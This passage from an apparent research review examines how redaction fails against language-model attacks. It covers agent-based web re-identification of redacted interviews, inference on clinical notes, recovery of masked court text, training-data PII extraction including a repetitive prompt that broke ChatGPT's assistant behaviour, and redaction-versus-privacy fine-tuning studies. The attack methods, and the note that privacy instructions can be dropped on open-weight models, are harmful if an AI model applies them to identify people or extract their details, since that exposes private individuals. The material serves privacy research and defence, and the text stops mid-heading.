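Wen and Li built AgentDoxx because nobody could check the matches in the Anthropic data. They started with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA, where participants usually say who they are and link to their own pages. A language model listed personal details from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview around each list, using eight questions modelled on Anthropic's and describing employers and publications without naming them. Wen and Li checked the transcripts and redacted the remaining names, as well as titles and companies that pointed directly to the speaker. Thirty paid evaluators could not tell the invented interviews from Anthropic's real ones, and were right 49.3% of the time.

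Wen and Li used 15 configurations of language models as attackers, each a model with a particular setting for reasoning or web search. Each configuration could make up to ten searches per transcript, with all results from r/IAmA removed. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of transcripts. They included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which have downloadable weights, so anyone can run them without a provider that might block the request.

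A response counted as correct if any of the names in it was right. Among six strong configurations, only 18% to 45% of the names offered were correct, so a reader without the answers would have had to choose between several people. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the models had rated with high confidence, the share of correct names rose to between 89% and 97%.

Without web search, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. The models could only have known these names from their training data, so keeping such models offline doesn't make redacted text safe from them. Kimi K3 often used search to confirm a name it already had. In 184 of its successful cases, it put the name into a query before any search result had shown it, and without search it still named 81% of those people. A model is unlikely to have memorized a private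 individual in this way.

Identifying the other people depended on search. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the models picked it out in 91% of cases, but no configuration's searches returned the right name in more than 53% of transcripts. The same limit appears in the results by occupation. On average, a configuration correctly named 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts.

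The success rate on AgentDoxx is much higher than the 43 matches in 1,250 that Wen and Li found in Anthropic's real interviews. The two figures come from different models, and the check on the real data was stricter, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of people, since everyone in AgentDoxx had a public page and the interview was written from it. The model that wrote the interviews was also instructed to include as many of the listed details as it naturally could. Wen and Li say their figures are not an estimate for the general population.

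### Presidio against twelve attackers

Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 of the transcripts and attacked them again with 12 of the configurations. They report that at least one attacker still named the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. They also tried a privacy instruction on transcripts without the extra masking, telling the model not to identify anyone or infer their identity. The table gives the share of the 143 people that each of seven attackers named, and the average for all 12.

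| Attacker | No defence | Presidio | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 79.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning | 95.1% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
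| Average of 12 | 75.1% | 62.0% | 21.6% |

The 85.3% applies only to transcripts that at least one attacker had already identified, so it does not mean that Presidio fails for 85% of people. Wen and Li grouped the 506 such transcripts, out of 822, by how many of the 15 attacker configurations had succeeded, then drew at random from each group to get the sample of 143. Kimi K3 identified about three quarters of the 506 but 97% of the sample, so the sample leans towards people who are easy to find.

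Counting a success when any of 12 attackers names the person can also inflate a result, because each extra attacker adds another chance to succeed. Here it seems to have made no difference, since Kimi K3 alone reached the same 85.3%. Either the other 11 named nobody that Kimi K3 missed, or the 85.3% is the best attacker's result rather than a combined one. When Wen and Li replaced true details with false ones in another test, the best single attacker named 57% of the people and the 12 together named 69%. The single-attacker figure is a better guide to what one attacker with one tool can do, while the combined figure is more useful for judging what happens when a text is public and many people try.

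Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because the transcripts had already lost most of their direct identifiers when Wen and Li made them. The test therefore shows that a second round of pattern-based redaction adds little, but not how much the first round achieved. No entity type covers the ordinary wording that remained, such as a role combined with a project and a period of years. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) tested a rewriting method designed to resist attackers that search the web.

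The privacy instruction lowered the average far more than Presidio did, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra with high reasoning stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more of them than before. In 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the name had already appeared in the model's search results, and 58% of such responses still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to search for them. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions. An instruction like this protects people only from users who can't change it, and an attacker with an open-weight model can leave it out.

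A model may link a person's records even when the user hasn't asked it to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten made-up records each, one without names, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7%. The match was much easier to find in such small tables than it would be in a company's customer files.

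### Clinical notes

Under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals can share patient records without consent if they first remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas. In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University tested what notes reveal after these identifiers are removed. They redacted 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of the university's hospital using Philter, a tool for clinical text that relies mostly on rules and word lists.

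The attacker first trains a BERT model on the redacted notes of 80% of the patients to predict six facts: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area is rich or poor, and whether the insurance is public or private. The model then predicts these facts for notes it has not seen. Finally, the attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who matches the predictions and picks one at random.

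The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence about the redaction, because sex is not one of the 18 identifiers and a note that mentions a pregnancy reveals it. Its predictions of the borough are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured them with AUC, on which random guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The model scored 82.8% on the original notes and 78.4% on the redacted ones, so removing addresses and other identifiers made little difference. Given only the diagnosis, it scored 58.6%, because some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods.

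At its best, the whole attack picked the right patient for 0.34% of notes. An attacker who guessed the most common value for every fact would be right 0.0091% of the time, so the redacted text made a correct guess about 37 times as likely.

Jiang and colleagues argue that 0.34% is a lower limit, since a real attacker could use outside information, such as social media, to narrow the group. But they also gave their attacker a complete database of the patients and redacted notes with the correct answers to train on, and few people outside a hospital have either. They multiply the rate by the 278 million people who live in American cities to estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This estimate holds only if each patient's note can be compared with a database of similar size. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many patients would match, and the chance of identifying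 the right one would fall to about a tenth.

An attacker can identify more patients by using the whole note. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to match redacted notes to patients, using records from Weill Cornell Medicine, another New York medical centre. They redacted the notes with three tools, including Philter. The best was a clinical version of BERT, but the attacker still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient after this tool had masked all the PII it identified. The gap between 9% and 0.34% is partly due to the method, because six broad facts cover only a small part of what a note contains.

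### Filling in the gaps in court judgments

An attacker may also try to recover the missing words themselves. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, did this with 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, in which people had marked the identifiers to mask. For each gap, software searches background documents for passages that fit the surrounding text, and a small language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, uses them to propose a value. The software writes the value into the judgment before moving to the next gap, so each answer can make later ones more or less accurate.

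Charpentier and Lison tried filling the gaps from top to bottom, from bottom to top, in random order, and starting with those easiest for the model. The order alone mattered little. Combining the answers from several orders by vote helped more, as did using a version of the model that reasons before answering, although it took 25 times as long. The table shows the share of masked items that the attacker recovered exactly.

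| What the attacker can read | Best single order | Voting | Voting, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, legal reports and synthetic articles | 12.1% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| The original judgments as well | 44.7% | 48.7% | 57.2% |

The attacker recovered only 6.6% of the direct identifiers using the general documents, even with reasoning and voting, but 81.5% using the originals. Redaction offers little protection when the original text is available elsewhere, which matters for chat logs because users paste in emails, articles and web pages.

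The 15.3% is the share of masked items recovered, and recovering an item does not necessarily identify anyone. Some items are also easy to guess. A masked country in one of these judgments is usually one of the court's 46 member states, and a model can often infer which one from the names of local courts and laws. The background documents also included articles that a language model had written from the original cases, so this attacker may have had more information than an ordinary web search would reveal.

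### Ordinary chats and the cost of a match

The evidence about ordinary chatbot users is much more limited. Ko and colleagues collected 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 users in their own group. A model chose 30 conversations with some private content, and the researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. An agent with web search read all 30 together and correctly named one person. It did so by combining an institution, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events in the chats with public career records.

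Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of people. The person the agent found had published research, as had the scientists in the Anthropic interviews. Ko and colleagues write that their cases can't show how often such matches happen.

They also tested search histories that AOL released in 2006. They selected 40 histories, from about 1.6 million long ones, in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. This 25% rate applies only to those 40 histories, which are among the most revealing in the collection.

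The cost of one match depends on how many texts an attacker has to try. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. On Hacker News, where two thirds of the attempts succeeded, that is $1.50 to $6 per person identified. For the scientists' interviews, with nine matches in 33 attempts, it is about $4 to $15. At Li's price of $0.50 per attempt, one pass through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would cost $625, or about $15 for each of the 43 matches. If only one chat log in 10,000 contained enough information to identify its writer, each match would cost $5,000 at the same price, though an attacker could reduce this by first discarding unpromising logs with a cheaper model.

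These averages matter little to someone looking for one particular person. An agent could probably find the town in Dana Whitlow's message by searching for news about a paper mill that closed last spring, for a few dollars at most. Finding a name would then require a public page that connects a nurse of about 41 with that town. A nurse may have no such page, whereas a scientist almost always has one because of their work.

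## Extraction attacks on trained models

Anyone who can send a prompt to a model can try to get out the personal details that it memorized from its training data.

### What the attacker knows

Lukas and colleagues sort these attacks by what the attacker already has. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the people in the training data and tries to collect as many real names, addresses and numbers as possible. In reconstruction, the attacker has part of a record and wants the rest. For example, if a company trained a model on Dana Whitlow's unredacted message, someone with the redacted copy would try to fill in [PERSON_1], and someone who knew the name would ask for the phone number.

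In inference, the attacker has the redacted text and a list of candidates. If the hospital employs 50 nurses, the attacker puts each name in the gap and picks the one the model gives the highest probability. A random pick would be right 2% of the time. Because the attacker only has to choose from a list, inference can succeed even when the model has memorized too little to generate the name unaided. Attribute inference is a different attack, which works even on people who don't appear in the training data.

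Models memorize training data to different degrees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls an item extractable if someone who has never seen the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. An item is discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the exact words that came before it in training.

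*PII-Compass* (2024) reports that more than 100 hand-written and machine-written prompts extracted the correct PII in less than 1% of cases, while prompting with the text that preceded the PII in the training data did so in up to 6%. A company auditing its own model can prompt with that text because it has the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. But outsiders can do the same if the company trains on its original chat logs and later releases a redacted copy, because the copy includes the text before each redaction.

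### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave the first large demonstration of an extraction attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 write 600,000 passages, starting from nothing or from a few words of web text. A model gives a high probability to text it has memorized, but also to repetitive text. They therefore compared GPT-2's probabilities with other measures, such as how far a file compressor could shrink the passage, and chose 1,800 passages they suspected were memorized.

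Web searches and a check against GPT-2's training data confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 selected passages repeated training text. Of these, 46 were non-news passages that named people, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. The 604 reflects how well the selection worked, not how often GPT-2 repeats its training data, because the researchers had already discarded more than 99% of the passages it generated.

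Nasr and colleagues applied the method to larger open models and then to ChatGPT. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a known text. ChatGPT at first seemed to leak very little, because its later training had taught it to answer like an assistant instead of continuing a document. They then found a repetitive request that made it stop answering like an assistant and write out unrelated text. They collected more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200.

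Nasr and colleagues checked a sample of the outputs ChatGPT produced under this attack for personally identifiable information (PII). Memorized PII appeared in 16.9% of the sample, and of the outputs that seemed to contain PII, 85.8% contained real PII. These figures do not measure how often PII appears in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it.

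### Two attacks from 2025

Two papers at the 2025 USENIX Security conference tried to make extraction more efficient and productive. One of them, *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on choosing prompts. The attacker starts with a small public model whose training data is known, tries every token in its vocabulary as a prompt, and counts how much real PII each one extracts. The attacker then selects 20 prompts that extract a lot of PII and produce different kinds of text, and uses them on the target model. One-token prompts did slightly better overall than longer ones, which Keum and colleagues attribute to the wider range of text that short prompts can produce.

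Keum and colleagues attacked four small models that they had trained further on two public email collections, so the results do not describe a product in use. One collection holds emails from Enron, an American energy company, made public during the investigation of its fraud. The attack recovered 6,079 of the 75,307 email addresses (8%) and 2,954 of the 19,228 phone numbers (15%) in the Enron training set from the largest model, Microsoft's Phi-2. Four older attacks recovered between 4,825 and 5,732 of the addresses from the same model.

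The Enron emails are also a weak test of what a model would leak from a private dataset. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* notes that public email collections are so widely used that a model may have learned them in pretraining, so further training may only bring back that data.

In *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues attacked four commercial models that they had not trained. They collected 50 public contact records for each of four professions (lawyers, accountants, doctors and journalists), put a few in the prompt as examples, and asked the model for another person in the same profession. A program searched the web for each answer and used those it could confirm as examples in later prompts. A simple learning rule favoured examples that had worked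 before.

| Model | Queries | Any confirmed match | Name, email and phone all confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,000 | 65.6% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,000 | 49.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,000 | 45.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,000 | 35.5% | 9.9% |
| All four | 8,000 | 48.9% | 14.8% |

Each confirmed match cost about $0.012. The headline success rate of 48.9% includes answers in which only the name and email address matched. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have worked out such an address from the person's name and job, and their learning rule treats these answers as failures. The true rate of recall is therefore between 14.8% and 48.9%.

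Lawyers and journalists also publish their contact details on purpose, so these details are likely to appear many times in a model's training data. However, about 23% of the records appeared on consumer information sites, most of which gather and expose people's personal data.

### Addresses that a model can guess

If someone asks a model for Dana Whitlow's email address, it will probably write the first name, a dot, the surname and a common provider. This guess is correct for many people, even if their address was never in the training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leakage is completion of this kind, which researchers have mistaken for memorization.

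Their test measures how much of the answer the prompt already contains. They ignore capitals and punctuation and calculate

$$c = \frac{\text{longest run of characters that the item shares with the prompt}}{\text{length of the item}}.$$

For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the provider's name separately, and average the two by length. Suppose that the prompt contains the words "email" and "Dana Whitlow", and that the address is dana.whitlow@example.com. All 11 letters before the @ sign are in the prompt, but no more than one letter in a row of "example" is. The score is

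$$c = \frac{11 + 1}{11 + 7} \approx 0.67.$$

The same name at Gmail would score 15/16, or 0.94, because "gmail" shares four letters with "email". An address such as nightheron77@example.com would score about 0.1, and a model that can produce it from the name alone must have encountered it. Luo and colleagues therefore count a correct answer as evidence of memorization only when the score is low.

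The researchers ran the test on three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on mC4, a public web corpus, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. They took 48,753 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| What the prompt contains | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
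|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before the item in training | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| The person's name, sometimes with the other contact detail | 172 (0.06% of prompts) | 12 (under 0.01% of prompts) |
| A general request that names nobody | 140 (0.29% of those generated) | 2,074 (0.28% of those generated) |

When the prompt was the exact training text, the email addresses the model recovered had an average score of 0.90, while those it failed to recover averaged 0.50. The success rate was close to zero for addresses scoring below 0.5. Phone numbers followed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues examined the phone numbers by hand and found that the prompt often contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two.

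When the prompt contained only a name and perhaps one other detail, 143 of the 172 recovered addresses were at Gmail, and most consisted of the person's name. All 12 phone numbers were Russian, and the email address in each prompt already contained the digits.

Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from repeating the test on 16,826 records of people who were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the models recovered these people's addresses at almost the same rate as addresses from the training data. A model that relied on memory would have done better on the people it had seen.

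Redacting Dana Whitlow's address from a training set protects it if the model would otherwise have memorized it, but the model can still guess the address from the name, which the attacker supplies.

Luo and colleagues' rule can also undercount memorization because it excludes addresses that consist of the owner's name, as many real ones do, even if the model memorized them. A few items remain under the rule. The largest model recovered a Belarusian email address with a score of 0 and an English phone number with a score of 0.2.

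### Which earlier results the critique affects

The critique applies most directly to attempts to recover a known person's email address. Cheng and colleagues also ran this kind of test, using one set of addresses from the Enron emails, all outside the company. GPT-4 found 1.5% of them when the prompt gave only a name, 32.4% when it also gave the email provider or employer's domain, and 65.6% when it gave the name, the domain and a short description of the person. The prompts that gave a domain also included examples with the same domain as the target, so the model could see how that organisation forms its addresses, and most of the improvement could come from better guessing.

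Phone numbers are much harder to explain this way. A US area code leaves about eight million possible numbers, and a name reveals none of the digits. Yet Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on people from the Pile, the open corpus in which Subramani and colleagues had counted email addresses, and it gave the right phone number for 26.9% of them from the name alone, which is good evidence of memorization. With a description and the area code, it gave the right number for 70.9%. The examples in the prompt may explain some of that increase, because they shared the target's area code and may have come from the same office.

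But the rate varied widely with the source. Given only names, GPT-4 recovered 3.6% of the phone numbers in a collection of news articles, while no model recovered more than 2.5% of those in the Enron emails in any version of the test. Cheng and colleagues attributed the low Enron rate to how rarely phone numbers appear in the emails. Models seem to memorize email addresses more easily. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained three models on synthetic clinical notes and found clear memorization of email addresses but hardly any of phone numbers or patient IDs.

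The critique does not undermine the two older studies either. Carlini and colleagues did not give GPT-2 a person's name to complete. Nasr and colleagues required a match of 50 tokens, which is far too long to be a lucky guess from a name.

Luo and colleagues' own test with no name in the prompt seems to point the other way, because so few of the generated items were real. But the 13-billion-parameter model still produced a fairly large number of real phone numbers, 2,074, none of which it could have copied from the prompt. Some of these matches are probably luck, because the model generated roughly 740,000 numbers, and an invented number with a valid country code may well belong to somebody. Some of the real email addresses were general ones that begin with "info" or "service".

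Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, extracted email addresses at a much higher rate from GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. They sent the model the same prompt 5,000 times, a prompt that imitated the layout of an email but named nobody. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses that appear in the Enron emails, or about one new real address for every 13 prompts, compared with one for every 4,600 in Luo and colleagues' test.

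The difference probably comes from the data and the prompt. The Enron collection contains many copies of the same messages, and Makhlouf and colleagues report that extraction increases with repetition in the training data and with model size. Their prompt also looked like the training text, whereas Luo and colleagues asked for a list of addresses. A few of the 374 could be chance matches, because Enron built most staff addresses from first name and surname.

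Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on Enron emails, but prompted it with either the preceding text or a name. Given the preceding text, GPT-J recovered 333 addresses, which had an average score of 0.77, against 0.55 for those it missed. That gap is much smaller than in the multilingual models, so guessing explains less of the result.

Luo and colleagues limit their conclusions to pretraining and to attackers who see only the model's output, and they exclude specialised PII attacks. Their study undermines estimates of how often a model reveals a particular person's email address, but it gives little reason to doubt that models repeat contact details that appear many times in their training data.

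### Unknown training data

To prove that a model memorized an item, a researcher has to show that the item was in its training data. Luo and colleagues could do this with mC4, and Makhlouf and colleagues with the Pile, because both datasets are public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training data for GPT-4o and Claude, so researchers studying those models use substitutes.

Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with about nine terabytes of web text gathered from other sources. A match of 50 tokens is convincing evidence of memorization, but their count leaves out any memorized passage that was missing from that text. Cheng and colleagues searched the web instead and assumed that any confirmed record came from the training data, although a correct guess would also pass that check.

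Cheng and colleagues also searched the Internet Archive and an old web crawl for the 4,088 answers that their first search had failed to confirm. They found 47 email addresses and 108 phone numbers, of which 37 addresses and 90 numbers were on pages that are no longer online. If the models memorized these details, taking a page down does not remove them from a model already trained on it. But the researchers searched for addresses and numbers separately as well as together, so some matches may belong to a different person.

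A model's output can look like personal data without being real. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, a model asked to continue a sentence about sending an email almost always writes something shaped like an address, whether or not the address exists. In Luo and colleagues' test without names, more than 99% of the addresses and numbers were not real ones from the corpus. A phone number that a chatbot appears to have leaked may therefore be invented, though it can still cause trouble for whoever has that number.

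### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack shows only that one method did not work. Keum and colleagues compared three attacks on the same copy of GPT-Neo, a small open model that they had trained on the Enron emails. Their own attack found 2,513 email addresses, the best version of Carlini and colleagues' attack found 2,477, and Lukas and colleagues' attack found 1,393. Together the attacks found 3,250 different addresses, and all three found 1,071 of them. The best attack missed 737 of the 3,250, or 23%.

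Attackers can also extract more personal data by making more attempts. When Keum and colleagues generated a million texts instead of 200,000, their attack found about 4,000 addresses from the same kind of model, although the rate of new finds dropped sharply. *PII-Scope* reports that tests with a single query per person understate leakage, and that repeated and varied queries raised extraction rates up to fivefold on a pretrained model.

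The same problem affects tests of whether a text was in the training data. Luo and colleagues tried eight such tests on passages containing email addresses, and none did much better than chance. They take this as a sign that the models memorized little personal data, but weak tests would produce the same result.

Training a commercial model to refuse or to answer in a certain style can hide memorized data without removing it. ChatGPT looked safe in ordinary tests until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that extracted its training data. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLM-PBE* that newer models seemed to protect their training data better than older ones, and that larger models might be easier to extract from. But Cheng and colleagues later extracted the most records from GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models they attacked. All four models in their test have since been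 replaced, so the extraction rates can't be applied directly to assistants in use at the end of 2026.

The counts also cover only the kinds of PII that software can recognise. Keum and colleagues used regexes to find email addresses and phone numbers in the output, and Flair to find names. Flair missed about a quarter of the ambiguous surnames in Pham and colleagues' test. If a model repeated the sentence about the nurse and the paper mill word for word, none of these counts would include it.

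## Fine-tuning experiments with and without redaction

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what data it was trained on. They can train one copy on the original text and another on a redacted version, attack both the same way, and attribute the difference in leakage to redaction. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4o or Claude. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, because a specialised dataset is small enough for researchers to repeat the training several times.

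### Four versions of GPT-2

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They used both original and redacted judgments, each with and without differential privacy (DP). They redacted the text by searching for 21 types of entity with Flair and Presidio's default tagger.

For the extraction attack, they generated 15,000 passages from each model without a prompt, about four million tokens in all, and counted how much of the training set's PII appeared. GPT-2's pretraining had already exposed it to some public figures, so they excluded any PII that the public model produced in 13 million tokens. They also ran a reconstruction attack and an inference attack with 100 candidates.

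| Measure | No defence | DP | Redaction | DP and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the PII recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of the output PII that was real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy, 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
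| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Redaction cut inference accuracy to 1%, the same as guessing at random among 100 candidates. The paper's abstract also reports a 3% extraction rate, but that figure is for differentially private training on unredacted text.

Membership inference tests whether a given sentence was in the training data. Redaction lowered its score only from 0.96 to 0.82, because a redacted sentence keeps most of its words and the model still learns them. Membership can reveal personal information even if no name leaks. If a company trained a model only on messages from staff asking about medical leave, anyone who could show that Dana Whitlow's message was in the training data would learn that Whitlow had asked about leave.

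Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The undefended model scored 9 and the redacted model 16, but much of that gap comes from the undefended model predicting names and other PII. With PII masked in its output, the undefended model scored 14, the same as the DP model. By that comparison, redaction made predictions slightly worse and DP did not.

### One tagger for redacting and scoring

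The zeros in the redaction column depend partly on how Lukas and colleagues measured leakage. They used the same taggers to redact the training text, list the PII an attacker could find, and recognise PII in the models' output.

Suppose the judgments contain 1,000 names and the taggers recognise 900 of them. The other 100 stay in the redacted training set. If the model memorises them and repeats 23, the measured leakage is still zero, because those names are not on the list and the taggers do not recognise them in the output.

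The test is only partly circular, because a tagger can miss a name in one sentence and find it in another, and such a name could count as a leak. The 0% result suggests that the model produced few of these names. But a surname that the taggers always mistake for a mineral or a company could never count, however often the model repeated it.

Lukas and colleagues list the shared tagger as a limitation. They also cite Pilán and colleagues' work on the same court's judgments, in which a tagger trained on hand-labelled judgments found 84% to 93% of the identifiers and one without that training found 77%. Lukas and colleagues conclude that redaction cannot fully prevent leakage. This is a reasonable inference from two separate findings, that taggers miss identifiers and that models repeat identifiers they have seen, but the study did not observe a missed identifier leaking from a redacted model.

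Those figures allow a rough estimate of the leakage that the test could not detect. If taggers miss between 7% and 23% of identifiers, and the model repeats 23% of what they miss, the share of all identifiers that leaks is between

$$0.07 \times 0.23 \approx 1.6\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.23 \times 0.23 \approx 5.3\%.$$

That range includes the 3% measured for DP, so the experiment does not show that redaction protects names better than DP does. The estimate assumes that missed identifiers leak as often as identifiers in unredacted text. They may leak less often, because redaction usually removes some of a name's mentions even when it misses others. Lukas and colleagues found that PII appearing half as often in the training set leaked about half as often.

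### What differential privacy changed

The guarantee that DP training gives has an exact form. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ is the training procedure and $O$ is any set of possible results, then

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. Lukas and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and a very small $\delta$, which they describe as similar to Apple's and Google's settings. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, one person's record could in theory make some result about 3,000 times as likely. The measured protection was much better than this worst case. Inference accuracy fell from 70% to 8% on the judgments, from 51% to 4% on Enron emails, and from 28% to 4% on online reviews of doctors and other health services.

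Some of the remaining leakage comes from repetition. DP protects each record, in this case a sentence, but a person's name may appear in many sentences. The undefended models sometimes repeated PII that had appeared only once in training, while the DP models never did. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a small group discussing a diagnosis. DP can hide whether any one of them wrote about it, but the model can still learn the diagnosis.

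The DP model trained on Enron emails repeated no real phone numbers, but it produced real email addresses. These usually resemble their owners' names, so some may be the kind of guesses Luo and colleagues described.

### Medical and legal chats with invented people

Few companies would now fine-tune GPT-2, and most train assistants on questions and answers, not court judgments. In May 2026, Furukawa and Oprea studied this more typical case in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*.

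The conversations begin with real questions and answers about health and law from Reddit. A language model added turns in which the user needs help that involves personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby hospital. All the details belong to invented people, each of whom appears in two or three conversations on average. No model could have seen these people during pretraining, so any link a model makes between a name and an address must come from fine-tuning or guessing.

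The attacker knows a person's name and wants the email address, city or date of birth. The attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. It extends many partial answers at once, so it does not discard a correct answer with an unlikely beginning. For cities and dates of birth, it then lowers the rank of answers the model favours for everyone, such as large cities. Furukawa and Oprea counted a success if the right answer was among the attacker's best 50. They also ran the same attack on the model before fine-tuning to see how often guessing would work.

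The table gives the results for cities in the medical chats, using the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The two middle columns show the share of cities recovered, and the last shows the gain in percentage points.

| What the attacker has besides the name | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 7.6 |
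| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 7.9 |
| Age, sex and similar background | 12.4% | 20.9% | 8.5 |
| A generic text in the style of the training chats | 7.6% | 22.3% | 14.7 |
| The person's own chat with the PII removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 |

The last row covers the case where a company trains a model on original chats and later publishes a redacted copy. The copy helps the attacker, but a generic text about a headache, written in the same layout, helps just as much. An attacker who knows what the training chats look like may therefore need to know little about the person.

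Email addresses followed a similar but weaker pattern, with a gain of 8.0 points from the name alone and 11.8 points from the redacted chat. Dates of birth were much harder to recover. Even with the redacted chat, the attacker found only 2.6% of them in 50 guesses.

Fifty guesses is generous, because an attacker with 50 candidate cities still has to work out which one is right. When Furukawa and Oprea allowed five guesses, an attacker who had only the person's name found 2.5% of the cities, compared with 0.4% before fine-tuning. The model had clearly learned something about these people, but the attacker could not recover most of their details.

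### What Presidio missed in the chats

Furukawa and Oprea then redacted the same chats with Presidio. Because they had inserted the personal details themselves, they could score Presidio against a list of the true values instead of another tagger's output. In the table, a detail counts as masked even if Presidio gave it the wrong label.

| Type | Share masked | Share of masks that covered real PII |
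|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

Presidio left 38% of the location mentions in the text and masked another 9% under the wrong label, for example a street address labelled as a person. The date detector masked ZIP codes and quantities of medication along with real dates. A model trained on this text would often receive a placeholder where a patient had stated a dose.

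They also fine-tuned models on the redacted chats and compared the quality of the answers. Quality fell only slightly on general measures. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical chats and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal ones, and the answers stayed about as close in meaning to the reference answers.

The loss was much larger on requests that depended on personal details, such as improving a draft email that contained a name and date of birth. The model trained on the original chats never put a placeholder in these answers. The models trained on redacted chats gave answers without placeholders only 64.3% of the time in the medical chats and 84.8% in the legal ones. In the other cases, they wrote something like "PERSON" or "DATE_TIME" instead of a detail that the user or a search result had just supplied, because they had learned from the redacted examples to put placeholders in answers.

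This measure only checks for placeholders, so an answer that names the wrong hospital would still pass. The original model's 100% score does not mean that every answer was good.

Furukawa and Oprea did not attack the models trained on redacted chats, so they measured redaction's drawbacks but not its benefits. Presidio masked every email address, so a model trained on the redacted chats could only guess them. Given a name and 50 guesses, the model before fine-tuning found 7.9% of the addresses, and the model trained on the original chats found 15.9%. Redaction would probably bring the rate back to around 8%, not to zero. Fine-tuning on redacted chats would probably still make cities somewhat easier to find, because Presidio left many locations in the text.

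### Details that appear only in the user's text

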